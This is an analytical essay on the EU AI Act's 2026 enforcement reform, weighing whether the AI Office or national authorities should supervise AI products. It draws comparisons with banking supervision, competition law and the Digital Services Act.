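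Governments objected less to central supervision of the frontier companies. Germany thought it important for the AI Office to oversee products from makers of models with systemic risk, as long as those products did not fall under other safety laws. It complained that the new rule depended on who had developed the model, not on the product's risk. Poland recognised "technical and organizational advantages", and Spain did not object to the division of competence. Much of the resistance concerned ordinary products and public bodies that the same rule would also cover.

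Austria argued that national authorities should enforce the bans on certain AI practices because market surveillance weighs the likelihood of harm, whereas some fundamental rights deserve protection however unlikely the harm is. The difference in method is real, but it does not show that the AI Office would apply the bans less strictly than a national market surveillance authority, which works under the same general law.

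Two proposals would have let a second authority act on AI systems on very large platforms if the first had not. Ireland wanted the AI Office to act only if the authority in the company's home country had not already acted on the same breach. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises amendments that reversed this order, so that the home authority could act if the Commission had not opened proceedings. Parliament adopted those amendments on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Electron Libre's *AI Act Omnibus* had reported resistance among Parliament's members to what some saw as a power grab by the Commission.

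Neither proposal survived the negotiations. The European Parliament's resolution of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced the March amendments with the agreed text, which has no such backup. Even Parliament's version would have left much of the power with the home country. If the Commission had ignored a complaint about Grok, Ireland, but not Latvia, could have acted.

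The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had given their view earlier, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026. According to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (2026), they supported making the AI Act easier to implement but insisted that this must not weaken fundamental rights, especially privacy and data protection. They also wanted a clear line between the AI Office's competence and that of the EDPS, and protection for the independence of data protection authorities.

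The legislators largely met these two requests. They set out the boundary in recital 31, which is less binding than an article, though an older article already gives the Supervisor its role. They wrote the independence of rights bodies into Article 77 itself and gave data protection authorities a role in supervising test schemes that use personal data. These provisions protect the work of data protection authorities under their own law, but don't give them power to enforce the AI Act when the AI Office does not.

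### Whether local officials will keep looking

An authority may gather less evidence if it can only request decisions rather than make them. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (2021), by Elena Carletti, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, models this problem with a central supervisor that makes all the decisions about banks but relies on local supervisors to collect the information. Collecting it takes effort, and the central and local supervisors have slightly different goals.

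In an example with invented figures, a national authority thinks a chatbot has a 20% chance of a serious fault and a 30% chance of a minor one. The authority gains 10 points if a serious fault is corrected. It loses 4 points if action is taken over a minor fault, because local schools depend on the product and an order would disrupt them. It also loses 1 point if it investigates, but nobody acts without an investigation.

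| Who decides after the investigation | Expected benefit to the national authority | After the cost of investigating |
|---|---|---|
| The national authority, which acts only on serious faults | 2 points | +1 |
| A tougher central office, which acts on every fault | 0.8 points | −0.2 |
| A more lenient central office, which acts on 40% of serious faults | 0.8 points | −0.2 |

The authority investigates only when it can decide for itself. In the other two cases, it is better off not knowing. A serious fault may then go uncorrected even though both supervisors would have wanted to correct it, or at least might have.

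Carletti and her colleagues found that this arrangement can produce worse information than either independent local supervisors or a central supervisor that collected its own. Banks may then take more risks. But a tougher central supervisor can also raise standards, which counteracts this effect, so they do not conclude that centralisation is always harmful. In the example, if the authority lost only half a point by investigating, it would investigate under the tougher office too, and that office would correct more faults.

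The AI Office depends less on local supervisors than the model's central supervisor does. It can test products, demand documents and inspect premises itself, and it would hardly use national evidence for dangerous capabilities. The model applies better to faults like the one in Riga, which the office is unlikely to discover on its own. An authority that makes a request also takes on work, because Article 75(2a) obliges it to help with the case. An official at a small authority may prefer to investigate an outside firm's app, because she can decide that case herself.

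Banking offers some evidence that local supervision matters. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, examines what happened after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. It compares the banks those offices had supervised with similar banks in the same place, over the same period, that had a different regulator. This helps separate the effect of a closure from that of a declining local economy, which would affect both groups.

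After the closures, the banks that had lost their local office paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than banks in the comparison group. The rules and the regulator's powers had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that examiners farther away learned less or visited less effectively, and that the banks took advantage.

The result supports having inspectors close to what they inspect, but those inspectors all worked for one regulator. The AI Office could in principle get the same benefit by placing its own staff in national capitals. Also, while a bank's loans and managers are in its home town, a chatbot's weights and engineers may be in California and its users everywhere. A local AI inspector is therefore close to the users, which helps in finding harm but not in checking what the company knew.

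Agarwal and his colleagues found that state examiners were lenient. Together with the study of the closed offices, this suggests that local officials can be good at finding problems without being the best people to decide what to do about them. The 2026 law divides the work in roughly that way, with national authorities reporting and the AI Office deciding. But it gives national authorities little reason to report. It also doesn't require the AI Office to publish how many requests it receives or refuses, so the public record may not show it if inspectors in Riga, for example, stop looking for problems.

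## Whether separate supervisors could share findings instead

Someone judging an AI product often needs to know what testers have found out about its model. The usual case for a single supervisor starts from this need, but meeting it does not require one body to hold all the power over both models and products, because the testers could pass their findings to whoever supervises the product.

### What a single office adds

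A finding is useful to a product inspector if it reaches her in time, she understands it and the law lets her use it. All of this is easier inside one office, but not automatic. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that the AI Office and the teams enforcing the EU's platform laws have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes, although all of them belong to the Commission.

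Separate bodies can also work together. In the United Kingdom, the regulators for finance, data protection, communications and competition run a joint forum that publishes an annual workplan. The forum deals mostly with policy, so it is weak evidence of how well regulators could share secret test results.

The number of faults corrected can depend on who keeps the power to act, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose model tests point to 100 faults in products, and the AI Office alone would correct 60. If only national authorities could act, and they received the findings in time in 70 cases and corrected 60% of those, they would correct 42. If the AI Office kept its power and passed on the 40 cases it had left uncorrected, the national authorities would correct about 17 more at the same rates, bringing the total to about 77.

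That probably overstates how well the national authorities would do, since the AI Office may not have pursued the weakest cases. But even if they corrected only one in five of the cases that reached them, the total would be about 66. In this example, sharing findings does worse than a single supervisor if it replaces the AI Office's power over products, but better if it adds to that power.

### National supervisors with a right to model findings

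The AI Act already has a limited procedure for passing on information about models. Suppose that in 2028 a Polish authority investigates a firm's recruitment tool that seems to mark down women who have taken a career break. The firm rents another company's model for the tool and cannot tell whether the model is at fault. That company refuses to hand over its test results.

Article 75(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies when an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the AI model. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then enforces access and must supply the information without delay, within 30 days at most. The authority must keep the information confidential.

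The procedure covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of little use before December 2027. It does not help an authority check a general chatbot with weak cyber filters, or an ordinary photo app under the ban on intimate images.

The AI Office also decides which information is relevant, and an authority that has not seen the rest can hardly argue that something is missing. Article 75(3) does not require the office to share information unasked, so if its testers discovered the career-break problem themselves, they would not have to tell the authority in Warsaw.

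The AI Office may be able to refuse a national authority's request. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Sweden noted that the general market surveillance law lets an authority refuse a request that would seriously impair its own work. Article 75(3) borrows that law's procedure for mutual assistance, so the AI Office might claim the same right. Article 88 more broadly lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over models whenever their own tasks require it, but it sets no deadline.

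Under a full right to findings, national authorities would supervise all products again. The AI Office would have to send relevant results, without being asked and perhaps within five working days, to named officials at these authorities, who could question the testers. Many more people could spot a fault and act on it, but each authority would need someone who could understand the results. An inspector who usually checks toys may not know how to interpret a report that a model completed nine of 12 simulated intrusions with its filters off.

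### A national authority that can act second

If the AI Office and national authorities shared competence, the office would keep its powers over products built on their provider's own models. A national authority could open a case if the office declined it or missed a deadline.

EU competition law has had a similar system since 2004. The Commission and national authorities enforce the same rules. A national authority informs the Commission when it starts an investigation, and again at least 30 days before it orders a company to end a breach. If the Commission opens its own case, the national authority loses its power over it. The authorities can exchange confidential documents but may use them as evidence only on the subject for which the sender collected them. The system shows that authorities at two levels can share business secrets, but they have not had to use it for detailed records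 of cyberattacks.

The history of the Digital Services Act is less encouraging. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the Commission's 2020 draft made national coordinators primarily responsible for supervising how the largest platforms manage systemic risks, with the Commission stepping in only over a suspected or established breach. The member states later gave the Commission exclusive powers over the platforms' systemic-risk duties. For the platforms' other duties, the final law lets the authority in the company's home country act if the Commission has not opened a case. In the talks on the AI Act reform, Ireland urged caution about centralising more powers until there had been time to assess whether this division worked.

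The Netherlands suggested wording that would have let the AI Office and national authorities supervise certain sensitive products in parallel. Without a rule on which authority acts first, a company could face two cases over one fault, and EU law restricts punishing anyone twice for the same act. Requiring the AI Office to go first would avoid most of this problem.

Deciding which refusals by the AI Office should allow a national authority to act is harder. If the office has investigated and found no breach, the company can fairly rely on that result unless new evidence appears, but there is no result to rely on if the office lacked the staff to investigate. Allowing national authorities to act only when the office lacked staff would address overload but not leniency. Both problems would be addressed if national authorities could act whenever they disagreed with the office, but this would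 lead to conflicting readings of the law.

### Joint teams of central and national staff

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. It assigns each bank a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and staff from national supervisors in the countries where the bank operates. An ECB official, usually not from the bank's home country, leads the team. National coordinators are responsible for particular subjects or places. National supervisors choose the staff they send, but the ECB can require changes.

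For the most important decisions, the team sends proposals to a Supervisory Board, which includes ECB representatives and one member for each participating country and normally decides by simple majority. The Board's draft becomes a decision unless the ECB's Governing Council objects, usually within ten working days. Senior ECB officials can take some routine decisions themselves.

The European Court of Auditors examined the system in 2016 and found that the ECB depended heavily on people it did not control. According to EU Reporter's summary, ECB staff led only 12% of on-site inspections at the large banks, and national supervisors supplied 92% of the inspection staff. The ECB also had little say over the skills of the joint teams. Central Banking's *Auditors’ report notes staffing and governance issues at ECB arm* adds that the Supervisory Board was overburdened and that the ECB should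 easily have foreseen the growth in its workload.

Some of these problems remained in 2023, when nine of 22 national supervisors were sending too few people to the joint teams and the ECB was taking too long to make final decisions on banks' capital, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). In its reply, the ECB (2023) acknowledged that its review cycle was long and said it was considering ways to shorten it. It argued that the delay did less harm than the auditors feared, because the teams should take account of events after the review's cut-off date.

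For AI, a team of AI Office evaluators and inspectors from several countries could supervise each large model maker. The Polish inspector on such a team would hear about the career-break problem when the evaluators did. The AI Office can already borrow national experts, and Article 74(11) allows joint investigations of categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries. But many national authorities have no AI testers to lend, so the shortage that the auditors found in banking would probably be worse for AI. Joint teams would also leave the final decision with one body. If the AI Office's management rejected a team's proposal, the team's national members could not take the case to their own authorities.

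### An independent agency

During the negotiations on the original AI Act, the European Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed a more independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, welcomed the idea in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The EU instead created the office inside the Commission.

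Others have suggested agencies with wider remits. In *Time for a European Data & Technology Agency*, Burwell (2022) proposed a body to implement the EU's new digital laws. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's enforcement powers over large platforms and general-purpose models and work with consolidated national regulators. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include several companies the agency would supervise.

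Zenner and Koomen would start with a coordination forum, then turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028 to 2034 EU budget period. The new agency would have independent powers over the largest platforms and model makers. The existing one mainly manages funding programmes under the Commission's supervision, so its role would change substantially. Zenner heads the office of Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who wants more staff for the AI Office, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

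The legal obstacle dates from 1958, when the Court of Justice ruled in *Meroni* that EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. In 2014 the Court accepted that an agency may exercise discretion within precise limits. A power to fine a company for leaving out a required label should therefore be fairly easy to delegate. The power to order changes to a model because of a serious concern about systemic risk, without proof of a breach, is more important for frontier risks but would be much harder to delegate.

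The think tank Bruegel became more cautious about an independent digital regulator as it worked through the details. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Half a year later, *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) recommended an agency for the Digital Services Act but found that one "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. Bruegel's *How can political European Commission be effective digital watchdog* gives the stability of the Digital Services Act's legal framework as one reason to start there. The AI Act hardly meets that condition, since the EU rewrote the Act's enforcement rules days before they took effect.

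Bruegel also describes how an independent agency might help the EU resist trade threats. Suppose the EU gains 5 points from a decision against an American company and loses 8 from a trade war. Without a threat, the EU enforces its law. If the United States credibly commits to retaliate, enforcing leaves the EU at −3 and dropping the case leaves it at zero, so the Commission drops it. An agency that cared only about enforcement would go ahead, which might make the threat pointless. But if the United States retaliated anyway, the EU would be worse off than if the Commission had given in.

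The evidence that independence improves enforcement is encouraging but limited. Bruegel cites a comparison of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, which found that formally independent authorities and larger ones had better reputations for quality. Other research found that the benefit of independence disappeared when governments kept some control in practice. An AI agency would therefore need protected funding and careful rules on appointments, though it would still be a single supervisor.

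### The arrangements compared

The ratings in the table are judgements about how each arrangement would work for same-provider products.

| | Information flow | Speed | Consistency | Protection against a missed problem | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Good: one office holds both kinds of findings | Medium: no handover, but one queue | Good: one body decides | Weak: no other authority can enforce the Act | Weak: the office belongs to the Commission |
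| National supervisors with a right to findings | Medium: depends on what the AI Office sends | Medium: several authorities can start, but each waits for findings | Weak: up to 27 readings | Good: any active authority can find and correct a fault | Mixed: the Act demands independence, but local employers may have influence |
| Shared competence | Medium: the file has to move with the case | Mixed: quick if the AI Office acts, slow if it declines | Medium: one authority per case, but not always the same one | Good: a refusal no longer ends the matter | Medium: a company has to win over two authorities |
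| Joint teams | Good: members work from the same file | Medium: no handover, but a longer chain of decisions | Good: one central decision | Medium: more people look, but one body decides | Medium: national staff can object, but the Commission decides |
| Independent agency | Good: if it covers both models and products | Slow at first: the EU must pass laws and move staff | Good: one body decides | Weak: no second authority | Good: if its funding and appointments are protected |

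Shared competence comes closest to keeping the advantage of a single office while restoring a backup supervisor. An independent agency would protect better against political pressure, but not against a fault that its own testers missed. The EU could combine the two, but it would then need new rules on both delegation and precedence.

### The case against sharing

Sensitive results can leak. If each of 28 authorities had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. The AI Office could send conclusions without the underlying records, but even a conclusion can help an attacker. Someone who learned that a chatbot's filters fail after 200 messages would know roughly how to get past them. Letting a few vetted officials read the results on the AI Office's premises would be safer, but slower for inspectors based elsewhere,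 such as in Riga.

Sharing findings also causes delay. Article 75(3) allows 30 days for a response, and by then a company may have replaced both the model and the filters, so the authority would have to ask again.

Sharing can also blur responsibility. After a serious incident, the AI Office could say it had passed on a warning, and the national authority could say the warning was too vague to act on. Banking is similarly divided between the ECB, which supervises large banks, and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with those that fail. According to EU Reporter, the two have a written agreement on exchanging information, but auditors concluded that it needed improvement and that lawmakers should consider aligning the two bodies' mandates.

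Experts who can interpret model evaluations are also scarce. If each of the 27 countries hired three, they would need 81, more than twice as many as work in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Most of those hired would otherwise be available to the AI Office or to the companies' own safety teams.

These objections are strong against sending every finding to every country, but weaker against shared competence, where the AI Office would pass on a file only when it declined a case, and only to one authority that wanted to take it. Few people would see the results, and the record would show who had the case at any time. Time would still be lost before the handover, but under the present law a case that the office declines may never go any further.

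### Changing how a single supervisor works

The EU could also keep the AI Office as sole supervisor and change its procedures, for example by separating those who investigate from those who decide. The Robert Schuman Foundation has proposed this separation for large mergers, with the Commission investigating and an independent authority deciding.

A milder form of separation would be possible within the AI Office. Model evaluators and product inspectors would share everything they knew, but officials who had assessed neither the model nor the product would decide whether to act. That would keep the information together and reduce the temptation to defend an earlier judgement. In competition cases, the Commission already asks officials from outside a case team to challenge the team's reasoning. But the AI Office has few specialists to spare for this, and all of them would still answer to the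 same director.

National authorities could also gain a right to contest inaction. Under the EU treaties, a government can already sue the Commission for failing to act, but it must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to state its position. If the Commission refuses and gives reasons, that counts as a position, and the government would then have to ask the court to annul the refusal. Judges would probably leave the AI Office considerable freedom to set its own priorities.

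A review by the AI Board would be faster. For example, five national authorities could ask the Board to review a refusal within a month, and a two-thirds vote could require the AI Office to open an investigation, but not to reach a particular result. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat, so someone else would have to prepare the file. This procedure would help with cases that interest several countries, but probably not with a chatbot that misleads people only in Latvian.

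It would be easier for the AI Office to publish its reasons for refusing national requests. In a short summary of each refusal, it could state whether it had found no breach, lacked evidence or lacked staff. If the details would help attackers, it could wait to publish until the company had corrected the fault. Outsiders could then see whether the office was refusing cases because it was overloaded, and whether it treated some companies more leniently than others.

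Austria wanted the AI Office to follow the same rules on independence, impartiality and resources as national authorities, but the final law did not require this. Those rules would give courts and auditors a standard for judging the office, though they could not remove the Commission's interest in trade.

Auditors need access as well as a standard. Five national audit offices concluded in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Growing audit gap in eurozone banking supervision* (2017) that when the ECB took over supervising large banks, national auditors could no longer examine that supervision and the European Court of Auditors did not receive equivalent powers. EUbusiness reported that the European auditors later listed three occasions when they were refused important information. In one, the Single Resolution Board insisted on removing data that came from the ECB. The AI Office is easier to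 audit because it is part of the Commission, whose spending and management the European auditors already examine. The EU could ask them to review a sample of the office's unpublished refusals every year, with technical experts helping them judge whether the office had missed something.
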